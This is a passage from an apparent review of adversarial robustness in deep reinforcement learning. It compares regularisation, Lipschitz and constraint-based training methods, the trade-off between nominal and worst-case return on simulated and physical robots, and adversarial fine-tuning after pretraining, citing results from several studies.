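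The difference between SA-Reg and Radial may come from their safety margins. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-Reg requires a fixed gap of 1 between the value ranges, even where the true values differ by less. The network then has to learn differences between actions that are larger than the true ones, and looser bounds increase the excess. Radial's margin gets smaller as the action values get closer.

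Zhang and colleagues compared convex relaxation with a search, which does not overestimate the change in output. With PPO, the search gave a higher worst-case return on all three robots they tested. The difference was largest on Humanoid (a return of 6,074 against 4,690), the robot with the most numbers in its observation. With DDPG the results were mixed, and on a pendulum-balancing task the relaxed version kept its full score of 1,000 under attack while the search version fell to 423. A search may miss the worst reading and so underestimate the change in output.

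None of these comparisons trained with a large perturbation budget. For a network with fixed weights, the arithmetic implies that certified bounds become useless at 15/255. Training may be able to avoid this, but the policy would be less responsive.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach is to make the network 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) built such a policy network, SortRL, in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*. Each unit adds trainable offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and forms a weighted sum. The weights are fixed and add up to at most 1, so no unit can amplify a change in its inputs. At ε = 15/255, no action's score can change by more than 0.059, however many layers the network has.

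This makes robustness easy to check. If the best action's score is at least 2ε above the second best, no permitted reading can change the agent's choice. Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary agent, then train SortRL to copy its actions. Early in the copying stage, the training loss mainly emphasizes correct copying, and later it puts more weight on widening the gap between the top two scores.

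On Freeway at 20/255, SortRL scored 27.2, compared with 21.2 for Radial trained on a series of rising budgets. On RoadRunner at 5/255, SortRL scored 40,905 and Radial 23,820. This second comparison favours SortRL because Oikarinen and colleagues had trained that Radial agent only for 1/255.

SortRL's bounds do not widen, but training still pushes the policy towards being constant. Suppose one state needs action a and another needs action b, each with a score lead of 2ε over the other action. The difference between the two scores must then change by 4ε from one state to the other. Each score can change by at most the distance between the states, so the states must be at least 2ε apart. SA-Reg has the same limit at zero penalty. Nie and colleagues report small losses in nominal performance on two simple control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander, and suggest that smoothness may have limited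 what the network could express. SortRL also requires a finite set of actions, so it does not apply directly to robots with continuous torques.

### One family of bounds

Andam and colleagues show that all three penalties can appear in upper bounds on the same quantity, the gap between nominal and worst-case return. They start by correcting the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound for SA-Reg. If R is the largest absolute reward, their version is

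J(π) − J(π under the worst attack) ≤ [ 2R / (1 − γ)² ] · (average change in π)

where the change is the total variation distance. At γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000R instead of about 19,800R, so the bound is as loose as before. They also average the change over visited states, as SA-Reg does in practice, where the original took the maximum.

The bound for Radial has two parts. The first, the Radial loss divided by 1 − γ, estimates the damage from changed actions in the states that the undisturbed agent visits. The second, a multiple of SA-Reg's penalty, covers the extra damage when those actions lead to different states. This is a good reason to use both penalties together.

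The bound for WocaR has the same form, but it is a weaker argument. Let G be the gap and B the SA-Reg bound on it. When the WocaR loss uses the current policy's worst-case values, dividing it by 1 − γ gives exactly −G. The WocaR bound then becomes G ≤ 2B − G, which rearranges to G ≤ B. It therefore gives no independent reason to add the WocaR loss, and reducing that loss would widen the gap. In training, the loss uses the previous policy's worst-case values, so it may still be useful, but the bound does not show why.

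### Adjusting the penalty weight during training

Most regularisation-based methods keep λ fixed, and researchers choose it by trying several values. Andam and colleagues instead state how much robustness they want and let λ change to achieve it. They call the approach RaC (robustness as a constraint). In RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the gap may be at most a fraction η of the nominal return. After each batch, the algorithm computes an upper bound C on the gap and updates

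λ ← max( 0, λ + step size · (C − η · |nominal return|) )

so λ rises when the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise. A third version, RaC-Mono, requires each update not to lower the worst-case return.

The bound is so loose that it is doubtful λ settles where the tolerance is met. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is at most 100R. A tolerance of 20% therefore allows a gap of 20R, and the SA-Reg bound guarantees this only if the average change in π is at most 0.001. For a normal distribution, the bound that Andam and colleagues compute would let the mean action move by only about 0.2% of a standard deviation. A policy that reacts to its readings will rarely stay within that limit, so λ may rise to its maximum value, which they chose by search. Their training curves show returns but not λ, so they don't show whether this happened.

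Andam and colleagues tested eight methods on three robots at the usual budgets, training each agent for 2 million steps. For each method and robot, they used 2,328 attackers with different settings: 1,296 for PA-AD, 600 for SA-RL and 432 for the robust Sarsa attack. Earlier studies used 30 to 216. The attacks alone took about 33,000 processor-hours. The table gives nominal return, followed by the lowest return across the three kinds of attack.

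| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR alone | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
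| WocaR with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA had a nominal return 12% lower than WocaR alone, but it scored 4,802 in the worst case, compared with −89 for WocaR alone. The method that Liang and colleagues published already included a version of SA-Reg's penalty, so it is closer to the combination of WocaR and SA-Reg than to WocaR alone. That combination was robust on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

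On every robot, one of the RaC methods had the highest worst-case return, but no single RaC method was best on all of them. On Hopper, RaC-SA had a slightly lower worst-case return than plain SA-Reg and a much lower nominal return.

The way Andam and colleagues selected agents may exaggerate some differences. They first chose agents with high nominal returns, then discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers and reported the most robust one left. The first step favours agents with a light penalty, which may be why SA-Reg's worst-case return on Walker2d was only 401. Zhang and colleagues had reported more than 2,000 for their SA-Reg agents, though against far fewer attackers.

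### When a stricter tolerance gives less

Andam and colleagues also trained their agents at three tolerances and measured the return under the robust Sarsa attack.

| Robot and method | 10% tolerance | 20% tolerance | 50% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
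| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

Loosening the tolerance to 50% lowered the return under attack in most cases, as one would expect. But on HalfCheetah, tightening RaC-Radial's tolerance from 20% to 10%, which demands more robustness, cut its return under attack from 4,680 to 888. Both Hopper agents also did somewhat worse at 10% than at 20%, while the other three agents did slightly better.

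The tolerance did not determine how much return the agents lost. The RaC-SA agent with the best worst-case return on HalfCheetah had trained at a tolerance of 50%, but the strongest attack removed only 4% of its return. On Walker2d, the RaC-Radial agent trained at a tolerance of 10% lost 17%, and the RaC-SA agent trained at the same tolerance lost 33%. The tolerance applies to discounted return, while these losses are in total reward, but that difference is unlikely to change which agents lost more.

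The score of 888 comes from a single setting with three training runs, and its standard deviation between episodes is 1,086. Andam and colleagues do not list the agent's nominal return, so it is unclear whether the agent could run well when it was not under attack or had never learned to run.

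## How large the trade-off is across control benchmarks

The nominal return that agents give up for robustness has varied more with the training method than with the task. Li and colleagues compared five methods on four simulated robots, using the usual perturbation budget for each robot. The change in nominal return ranged from a 72% loss to a 20% gain.

The effect of the perturbation budget is harder to measure. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) warns that too large a perturbation can keep an agent from learning any meaningful policy. To find the budget at which this happens, researchers have to train separate agents at several budgets, but most use only the customary value.

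### Five methods at the customary budgets

The table gives the change in nominal return compared with ordinary PPO, calculated from Li and colleagues' results.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPO | −32% | −55% | −72% | −68% |
| Radial | +6% | −46% | −6% | −19% |
| WocaR | +18% | −9% | −6% | −24% |
| SA-Reg | +14% | +5% | −5% | 0% |
| BARPO | +20% | +2% | −4% | −7% |

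ARPO, which trains against the strongest adversary, lost far more performance than most of the other methods. Across the other four, the median change was a loss of about 5%, and six of the sixteen results were gains.

All four of these methods raised nominal return on Hopper, possibly because the robot fell less often. The ordinary agent's return had a standard deviation of 638 between episodes, which suggests that some episodes ended early. The standard deviation was 35 for WocaR and 20 for BARPO. An agent that can act well on slightly wrong readings may also recover better when it stumbles. But the return of Radial's agent varied even more than the ordinary agent's and was still higher on average, so lower variation can't explain every gain.

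Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the strongest attack found is present in a fraction p of episodes. Robust training then raises the average return only if

p > nominal loss / (nominal loss + worst-case gain)

On HalfCheetah, ARPO reduced nominal return by 3,636 points and increased worst-case return by 1,292, so it raises average return only if attacks occur in more than 74% of episodes. For BARPO on the same robot, the threshold is 6%. For Radial on Walker2d, it is 96%, because nominal return fell by 2,131 points and worst-case return rose by only 90.

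These percentages also depend on the ordinary agent's score, and a weak baseline can make the trade-off look very small. Li and colleagues' ordinary HalfCheetah agent scored 5,048, while the one that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 scored 7,117. SA-Reg's score of 4,780 is 5% below the lower baseline and 33% below the higher one.

### When the adversary disturbs actions

The adversaries in these experiments falsified the agent's observations. An adversary that disturbs actions leaves the agent with accurate observations, so it can correct for each disturbance at the next step. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give this as a reason to expect attacks on actions to be less effective.

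Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, found little or no loss of nominal performance with one kind of limit on the attack and a moderate loss with another. Their agents had to land a simulated spacecraft while an attacker altered its two engine commands, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. The attack budget was 1, enough to switch off the main engine when it is at full power.

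The experiments used two limits on the attack. Under the ℓ1 limit, the sizes of the changes to the two commands may add up to at most 1. Under the ℓ2 limit, their squares may add up to at most 1, so the attacker can change both commands by about 0.71 at once. Every attack allowed under ℓ1 is also allowed under ℓ2, so the ℓ2 attacker has more freedom at the same nominal budget.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Under ℓ1 attack | Under ℓ2 attack |
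|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Trained under ℓ1 attack | 2.21 | 2.39 | – |
| Trained under ℓ2 attack | 1.74 | – | 2.00 |

Scores above 2.5 mean the craft landed and turned off its engines, and scores below 1 mean it crashed or flew out of view. Training against the ℓ1 attacker did not lower the nominal score on average, while training against the ℓ2 attacker lowered it by 21%. The ℓ2 agents also took longer to reach a steady score, roughly 9,000 episodes compared with 4,500.

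Both robust agents scored higher under attack than without one, so the attack was not the worst possible. Tan and colleagues' attacker pushes the agent towards actions to which it assigns low probability, without access to the reward, and some of those actions were evidently better than the agent's own choices. Tan and colleagues suggest that the attacks also led the agents to explore landings that ordinary training had missed.

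An agent that sees the true state can still be vulnerable to attacks on its actions. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues trained an adversary to steer a simulated vehicle to a destination it chose. In the simpler of two navigation tasks, the adversary succeeded about 11 times per episode, while the agent reached its own goal less than once. Adversarial training combined with transfer learning, which starts from a trained agent, halved the rate of successful attacks. Agents that often used the most extreme actions available were harder to steer even without such training.

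*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) also describes a trade-off on MuJoCo robots between average performance in the training environment and robustness in a different one.

### What happens as the training budget grows

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained networks at a range of perturbation budgets using supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The network doesn't have to discover rewards by trial and error, so when training fails, a shortage of rewards can't be the cause.

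In one task, an image network recognises a person's gestures and signals a mobile robot to start, stop or do nothing. Budgets are in brightness steps on a 256-level scale. Lechner and colleagues attacked every trained network at a budget of 8, regardless of its training budget. The table gives accuracy on new, undisturbed images, then accuracy under attack. ResNets are conventional image networks, and ViT-Large is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

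| Training ε | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% / 2.3% | 85.9% / 3.8% | 85.9% / 20.8% |
| 1 | 86.1% / 18.9% | 82.9% / 20.7% | 89.9% / 35.3% |
| 2 | 76.0% / 55.3% | 76.1% / 54.8% | 89.6% / 67.1% |
| 4 | 68.6% / 77.0% | 41.5% / 44.4% | 71.0% / 77.4% |
| 8 | 51.8% / 60.7% | 41.7% / 43.9% | 47.2% / 58.0% |

Accuracy under attack is sometimes higher than accuracy without an attack because it is measured on different images, which are more like the training data.

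ResNet101 appears to have collapsed at ε = 4. In the new images, 190 of 459 show the idle gesture, so a network that always answered "idle" would be right 41.4% of the time. In the original data it would be right 44.6% of the time, with or without an attack. ResNet101's scores at budgets of 4 and 8 are very close to these figures and hardly varied between training runs. The network probably ignores the image, which would explain why its accuracy under attack rose from 21% at ε = 1 to 44%.

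The losses at the largest budget point to a failure of training rather than an effect of the objective itself. A network trained successfully against attacks of size 8 should resist them at least as well as one trained against smaller attacks. But all six networks in the study resisted size-8 attacks better after training at a budget of 2 or 4 than after training at 8. Training at 8 also lowered accuracy without attacks.

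Adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, prevented this failure in the largest network, ViT-Large. Trained this way at ε = 8, ViT-Large reached 88.9% on undisturbed images and 89.7% under attack. The same method did not prevent the failure in any of the three ResNets at that budget. The budget at which training collapses therefore depends on the network and the training method as well as the task.

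Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to nominal accuracy still outweighs the improvements from newer methods by an order of magnitude. Their best gesture-recognition result is more encouraging, since ViT-Large with weight perturbation was only about 5 points less accurate on undisturbed images than the most accurate ordinary network, which scored 94.1% on those images and 0.8% under attack. By the break-even formula, the robust network would be worthwhile if attackers altered more than about 6% of images. However, it falls just short of the 90% accuracy that trials with a physical robot suggested was necessary.

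Their driving experiment supports the pessimistic conclusion more strongly. Networks learned to steer from a human driver's recordings, at every whole-number budget from 0 to 8, and then drove a car in a simulator. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. At the larger budgets, none of the networks could drive safely, although a network with 7.7 million weights and a vision transformer with 2 million did better than the basic network with 440,000.

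### Trials on physical robots

The physical trials came a year earlier, in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021). Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a four-wheeled robot that follows its operator at a distance of about a metre. One network detects the operator's gestures in camera images, and another controls the robot's movement using distances from a laser scanner.

Gesture networks were trained at perturbation budgets of ε = 0, 1 and 2, all too small for a person to see, and tested in seven scenarios. They misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures respectively, counting only mistakes that switched the robot on or off. Their accuracy on undisturbed images was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9%. The loss of about 6 points at ε = 1 therefore did not increase the number of switching mistakes, while the larger loss at ε = 2 produced nine times as many.

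For the movement network, the researchers replaced ε with three increasingly strict safety rules, called levels 1 to 3. All three forbid the robot to drive forward when something in front of it is less than 20 cm away. Level 1 applies when three neighbouring laser rays detect the object, and level 2 when a single ray does. Level 3 extends level 2 to scenes in which the other rays measure up to 4 m, instead of 3 m.

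| Safety level | Accuracy on undisturbed scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks resisted such attacks. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only when the robot had to drive forward, for example along a narrow hallway. This is consistent with over-conservatism because the rule trains the network to avoid driving forward in scans that can resemble safe ones.

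A small change in the rule caused the sharp drop at level 3. Loose bounds may partly explain the drop, because the researchers enforced the rules with interval bound propagation, and each of 541 distances could vary over several metres. In the 2022 study, increasing the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million weights raised accuracy at level 3 only from 51.8% to 53.9%.

Huang, Choi and Figueroa (2023), in *Trade-Off Between Robustness and Rewards Adversarial Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a better result on a physical robot. Their method, TBRR, is for large disturbances such as failed perception and physical pushes. It attacks both the agent's observations and its estimates of each action's return, and its objective balances reward against robustness. TBRR outperformed the methods they compared it with on two simple balancing tasks, opening and closing doors, and grasping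 objects with a camera-guided, seven-jointed arm.

The arm learned to grasp in simulation, then succeeded in 70% of attempts on a real robot with impaired sensors and physical disturbances, without further training. This shows that adversarial training can be useful on real hardware. But a single success rate doesn't measure the size of the trade-off, because it depends on both how well the arm normally grasps and how much the disturbances reduce its performance.

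### Disturbances that the budget does not cover

Robust training can also make an agent more vulnerable to changes its adversary never produced. In Lechner and colleagues' driving experiment, adversarial training made every type of network worse in autumn and at night, conditions absent from the training data. The harm was greatest in autumn.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found a similar problem on Atari games. Korkmaz compared ordinary deep Q-networks with networks trained using SA-Reg and Radial. The comparison used changes to the screen image that required no knowledge of the agent, including blurring, rotation, shifts, compression artefacts, and changes in brightness and contrast.

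Korkmaz found that ordinary agents did better than robust ones across a wide range of settings for brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. The difference was clearest for brightness, where adding between 3.1 and 20 to the pixel values reduced the robust agent's score almost to the minimum but barely affected the ordinary agent.

Another comparison, on BankHeist and Pong, gave mixed results. It used settings that Korkmaz had chosen to damage ordinary agents, and most of the changes removed nearly all of every agent's score. But on BankHeist, blurring removed 98% of the ordinary agent's score and only 0.3% of the SA-Reg agent's, so robust training did not make agents worse against every natural change.

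Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial attacks mainly add fine detail to an image, while a change in brightness affects its broad features. Training against one may leave the agent vulnerable to the other. The blurring result fits this explanation, since blurring removes fine detail that the SA-Reg agent may have learned not to rely on.

The size of the changes may also matter. If Korkmaz measured brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change of 3.1 is about three times the common training budget of 1/255. But Oikarinen and colleagues' Radial agent, trained at 1/255, lost only 12% of its BankHeist return to a PGD attack at 5/255, a budget that allows a uniform change of 3.1. Either the effect differs between games and agents, or PGD missed a simple but harmful change.

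### The same methods and budgets in two studies

The procedure for choosing and testing agents can change worst-case returns more than the choice of method. Li and colleagues tested three of the same methods as Andam and colleagues, on three of the same robots and at identical budgets. The table gives nominal return followed by worst-case return. Li and colleagues' WocaR includes a penalty like SA-Reg's, so the table compares it with Andam and colleagues' version that includes that penalty.

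| Robot and method | Li and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, SA-Reg | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,054 / 4,028 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,786 / 4,397 |
| Hopper, SA-Reg | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,555 / 1,129 |
| Hopper, Radial | 3,254 / 993 | 3,487 / 859 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,147 / 1,151 |
| Walker2d, SA-Reg | 4,875 / 997 | 6,129 / 401 |
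| Walker2d, Radial | 2,531 / 426 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Walker2d, WocaR | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

The nominal returns differ by at most 26%, but the worst-case returns differ by up to a factor of four. This also changes how the methods compare. On Walker2d, Li and colleagues found SA-Reg and WocaR about equally robust, but in Andam and colleagues' tests, WocaR's worst-case return was eleven times as high as SA-Reg's.

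Andam and colleagues' use of 2,328 attackers per agent cannot explain the higher scores on HalfCheetah, because adding attackers can lower the worst score found but not raise it. If each attacker independently had a 1% chance of finding a serious weakness, 30 attackers would find it about a quarter of the time, and 2,328 would almost certainly find it. Real attackers often fail for the same reasons, so adding more helps less in practice, but it still makes finding a weakness more likely.

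The choice of agent is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues reported the median of 17 agents, while Andam and colleagues reported the most robust agent from their search. If one agent in ten had a worst-case return above 4,000 and most of the others were near 1,300, the median agent would score about 1,300, but the best of 20 would exceed 4,000 about 88% of the time. A developer should therefore expect something like the median from a single training run, but might match the selected agent with enough runs and tests.

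The training settings may also differ in how much they favour robustness. On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues' Radial agent had a 14% lower nominal return than Li and colleagues' agent and lost less than 1% of its own return under attack. A heavier penalty could produce this pattern, so the two agents may reflect different compromises between performance and robustness that the same method can reach.

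The studies also average their results differently. Li and colleagues reported the mean over 50 episodes. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. The two averages can differ widely for a walking robot that either falls early or runs well. If it scores 400 in 77% of episodes and 5,400 in the rest, its mean is 1,550, but its interquartile mean is 400.

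These invented numbers closely match Andam and colleagues' result for SA-Reg on Walker2d, which had an interquartile mean of 401 and a standard deviation of 2,097. That agent's ordinary mean could easily be higher than the 997 in Li and colleagues' study, so it is unclear which of the two agents was more robust.

### The measurements side by side

The table compares robustly trained agents or networks with ordinary ones from the same study. Where it lists several budgets, the results are in the same order. Among the reinforcement-learning agents, only those on RoadRunner trained at several budgets, and they did not collapse. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues kept the budget fixed and varied how often the attack occurred. The table therefore doesn't show the budget at which training starts to collapse on a simulated robot. It shows that training can collapse at a commonly used budget and that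 a larger budget doesn't always give more protection.

| Study | Task | Disturbed component | Training budgets | Nominal change | Robust change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ARPO | Four MuJoCo robots | Observations | 0.05 to 0.15, one per robot | −32% to −72% | Worst case rose by 922 to 4,755 points |
| Li and colleagues, other four methods | Four MuJoCo robots | Observations | 0.05 to 0.15, one per robot | −46% to +20% | Worst case rose by 90 to 5,932 points |
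| Zhang and colleagues, 2021, plain ATLA | Four MuJoCo robots | Observations | 0.05 to 0.15, one per robot | −14% to −30% | Worst case rose by 340 to 2,830 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, gradient attack | Hopper | Observations | 0.075, on half or all steps | −95%, −99.8% | No gain |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, CAR-DQN | RoadRunner | Screen image | 1/255, 3/255, 5/255 | +13%, +8%, −3% | From 0 to 49,456, 43,578, 39,235 |
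| Tan and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Actions | 1 (ℓ1), 1 (ℓ2) | 0%, −21% | From 0.74 to 2.39, from 0.60 to 2.00 |
| Lechner and colleagues, 2022, ResNet50 | Gesture recognition (supervised) | Camera image | 1, 2, 4, 8 brightness steps | From 93.5% to 86.1%, 76.0%, 68.6%, 51.8% | From 2.3% to 18.9%, 55.3%, 77.0%, 60.7% |
| Lechner and colleagues, 2021 | Physical robot following a person (supervised) | Laser scan | Safety levels 1, 2, 3 | From 7 scenarios completed to 5, 4, 0 | Resisted attacks that could cause a collision |

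## Pretraining the agent before the adversary is introduced

If a beginner rarely reaches a reward under attack, an obvious remedy is to let the agent learn the task before adding the adversary. Researchers often do this by default. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes a fully trained agent as the classical starting point for adversarial training, and Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) write in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* that common methods add attacks after ordinary training. However, the agent may then lose the skill it learned when it trains under attack.

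### How much a head start can help

Suppose again that a task requires 100 acceptable steps in a row and that an agent can learn if at least one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The table shows how many otherwise acceptable steps an attack can spoil before successes become too rare for the agent to learn.

| Chance of an acceptable step, no attack | Success rate, no attack | Largest share of steps the attack may spoil |
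|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 5.7% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 6.7% |

Improving the agent from 0.95 to 0.99 more than triples the strength of the attack it can withstand. Further pretraining adds little, because even a perfect agent almost always fails once the attack spoils 7% of its steps.

The calculation assumes that an attack does the same harm at every skill level, which may overstate the benefit of pretraining. Ordinary training often produces fragile agents, such as Zhang and colleagues' Ant agent, which scored below zero under a learned attacker. If that agent faced the same attacker at the start of adversarial training, it might earn as little reward as an untrained agent.

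Pretraining could also help an agent avoid the trap in Li and colleagues' two-state example. Ordinary training there leads to the policy that always plays a₁. Introducing an adversary later would not change that policy, but only because it is the best one both with and without an attack.

Lee and colleagues compared untrained and pretrained agents in navigation experiments where an adversary alters a vehicle's commands. The untrained agents did not become robust, whether the adversary learned alongside them or had already finished training. The pretrained agents, which could already navigate, learned to resist an adversary that had finished training in three of five runs. Under the diagnostic test for collapse, this pattern suggests that the untrained agents never reached useful rewards.

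The successful method raised the number of goals reached per episode under attack from about 1 to 5.7, but lowered the number reached without an attack from 11.5 to 9.4. Lee and colleagues suspect that the attacks in the failed runs were too strong to leave a useful learning signal. Schott and colleagues try to avoid this problem by fine-tuning with weaker attacks.

### How fine-tuning erases a skill

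In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied why pretrained agents lose skills, using tasks without an adversary. They divided a task's states into those close to the start and those the agent reaches only later. One network controls behaviour in both, so an update that improves behaviour in the early states can also change it in the later ones. If the agent seldom reaches the later states, it has little experience there to correct any damage.

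In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to complete four jobs in sequence. Its pretrained policy could do the last two but not the first two. During fine-tuning it lost the later skills before it could use them, and it ended up no better than an agent trained from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy π*:

L = L_RL + c · (average over stored states of KL(π* ‖ π))

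Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is the weight of the penalty. The stored states come from pretraining, so they cover the later jobs. With this penalty, the arm completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

An adversary can produce the same conditions. A robot that stays upright with probability 0.999 per step reaches its 500th step in 61% of episodes. If an attack lowers that probability to 0.99, the robot reaches that step in fewer than 1% of episodes. It then practises almost only its first strides, and its ability to run at full speed may decay.

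*Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports such a loss in a game where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. Fine-tuning the runner against a single adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against its normal opponent. A runner trained against one of the two opponents, chosen at random each episode, forgot much less, and the normal opponent won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before fine-tuning. Neither fine-tuned runner was robust in general, since newly trained adversaries beat both at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original.

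### From recorded data to faulty motors

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, pretrained simulated robots entirely on recordings. Each recording lists an expert's states, actions and rewards, and the agent learns from it without acting. The learning algorithm, TD3+BC, looks for the policy that maximises

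Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is the expert's recorded action. The second term keeps the agent close to the expert, because its value estimates for actions absent from the recordings can be far too high. But it also stands in the way of robustness. The recordings contain no faulty motors, and compensating for one may take actions that the expert never used.

After 5 million steps of pretraining, Ayabe and colleagues dropped the second term and let the agent practise in the simulator for 1 million steps. With probability q, a disturbance δ changed the torque on each joint:

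executed torque = (1 + δ) · intended torque,  |δ| ≤ ε

The value of ε was 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. At ε = 0.3, a motor delivers between 70% and 130% of the commanded torque. A search algorithm found values of δ in advance that harmed the pretrained policy, and these stayed fixed throughout an episode, as they might for a worn motor. The probability q was 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots.

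The table gives each agent's undisturbed score, followed by its score when the disturbance was always present. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| From scratch, under attack | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| Recordings, then practice without attack | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
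| Recordings, then practice with random disturbances | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Recordings, then practice under attack | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Pretrained agents that then trained under attack outscored agents trained under attack from scratch on every robot, with and without the disturbance. The scratch agents may have scored low mainly because they had no expert to learn from. The comparison includes no agent trained from scratch without attacks, so it can't establish that pretraining protected agents from the adversary. The scratch agents also scored well above the random level, so they had not collapsed.

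Hopper's nominal score fell from 111.1 to 84.3 with adversarial fine-tuning. It also fell to 88.5 with fine-tuning that included no disturbance, so most of the decline seems to come from fine-tuning itself. Removing the term that tied the agent to the expert may have contributed, but when Ayabe and colleagues kept it during adversarial fine-tuning, the agents improved more slowly and ended slightly worse.

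The robust scores may also be too high, because the test disturbances targeted the pretrained policy and not the fine-tuned one. Another test recomputed the disturbance at every step, again to harm the pretrained policy. On Ant, fine-tuning on constant disturbances protected the agent against that kind of motor fault but made it more vulnerable to the recomputed kind, where it scored 49.6 and the pretrained agent scored 72.1. An agent fine-tuned on recomputed disturbances scored 97.1 in the same test.

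### Three schedules for how often attacks occur

Ayabe and colleagues then compared three ways of setting q while keeping ε constant. The fixed schedule is the one above. The linear schedule raises q by the same amount at each update. The adaptive schedule regularly measures the agent's score R under attacks at the current frequency and smooths it:

R̄ₙ = 0.9 Rₙ + 0.1 R̄ₙ₋₁
q ← q + η (R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁)

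with q kept between 0 and 1. The step size η was 1.0 for Hopper, 0.7 for HalfCheetah and 0.3 for Ant. Successive changes add up to η times the total improvement, unless q reaches one of its limits, so attacks stop becoming more frequent when the agent stops improving. Ayabe and colleagues set the top of the linear schedule so that it had the same average q as the adaptive one.

The table again gives scores without and with the disturbance, after 1 million or 3 million steps of practice.

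| Robot | Fixed, 1M | Linear, 1M | Linear, 3M | Adaptive, 1M | Adaptive, 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 84.3 / 83.5 | 95.1 / 30.7 | 76.5 / 79.1 | 100.2 / 87.9 | 97.5 / 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 89.7 / 55.3 | 91.7 / 58.7 | 88.7 / 76.4 | 89.0 / 63.4 | 93.0 / 75.1 |
| Ant | 130.0 / 91.6 | 125.0 / 84.6 | 123.7 / 117.7 | 124.8 / 98.2 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

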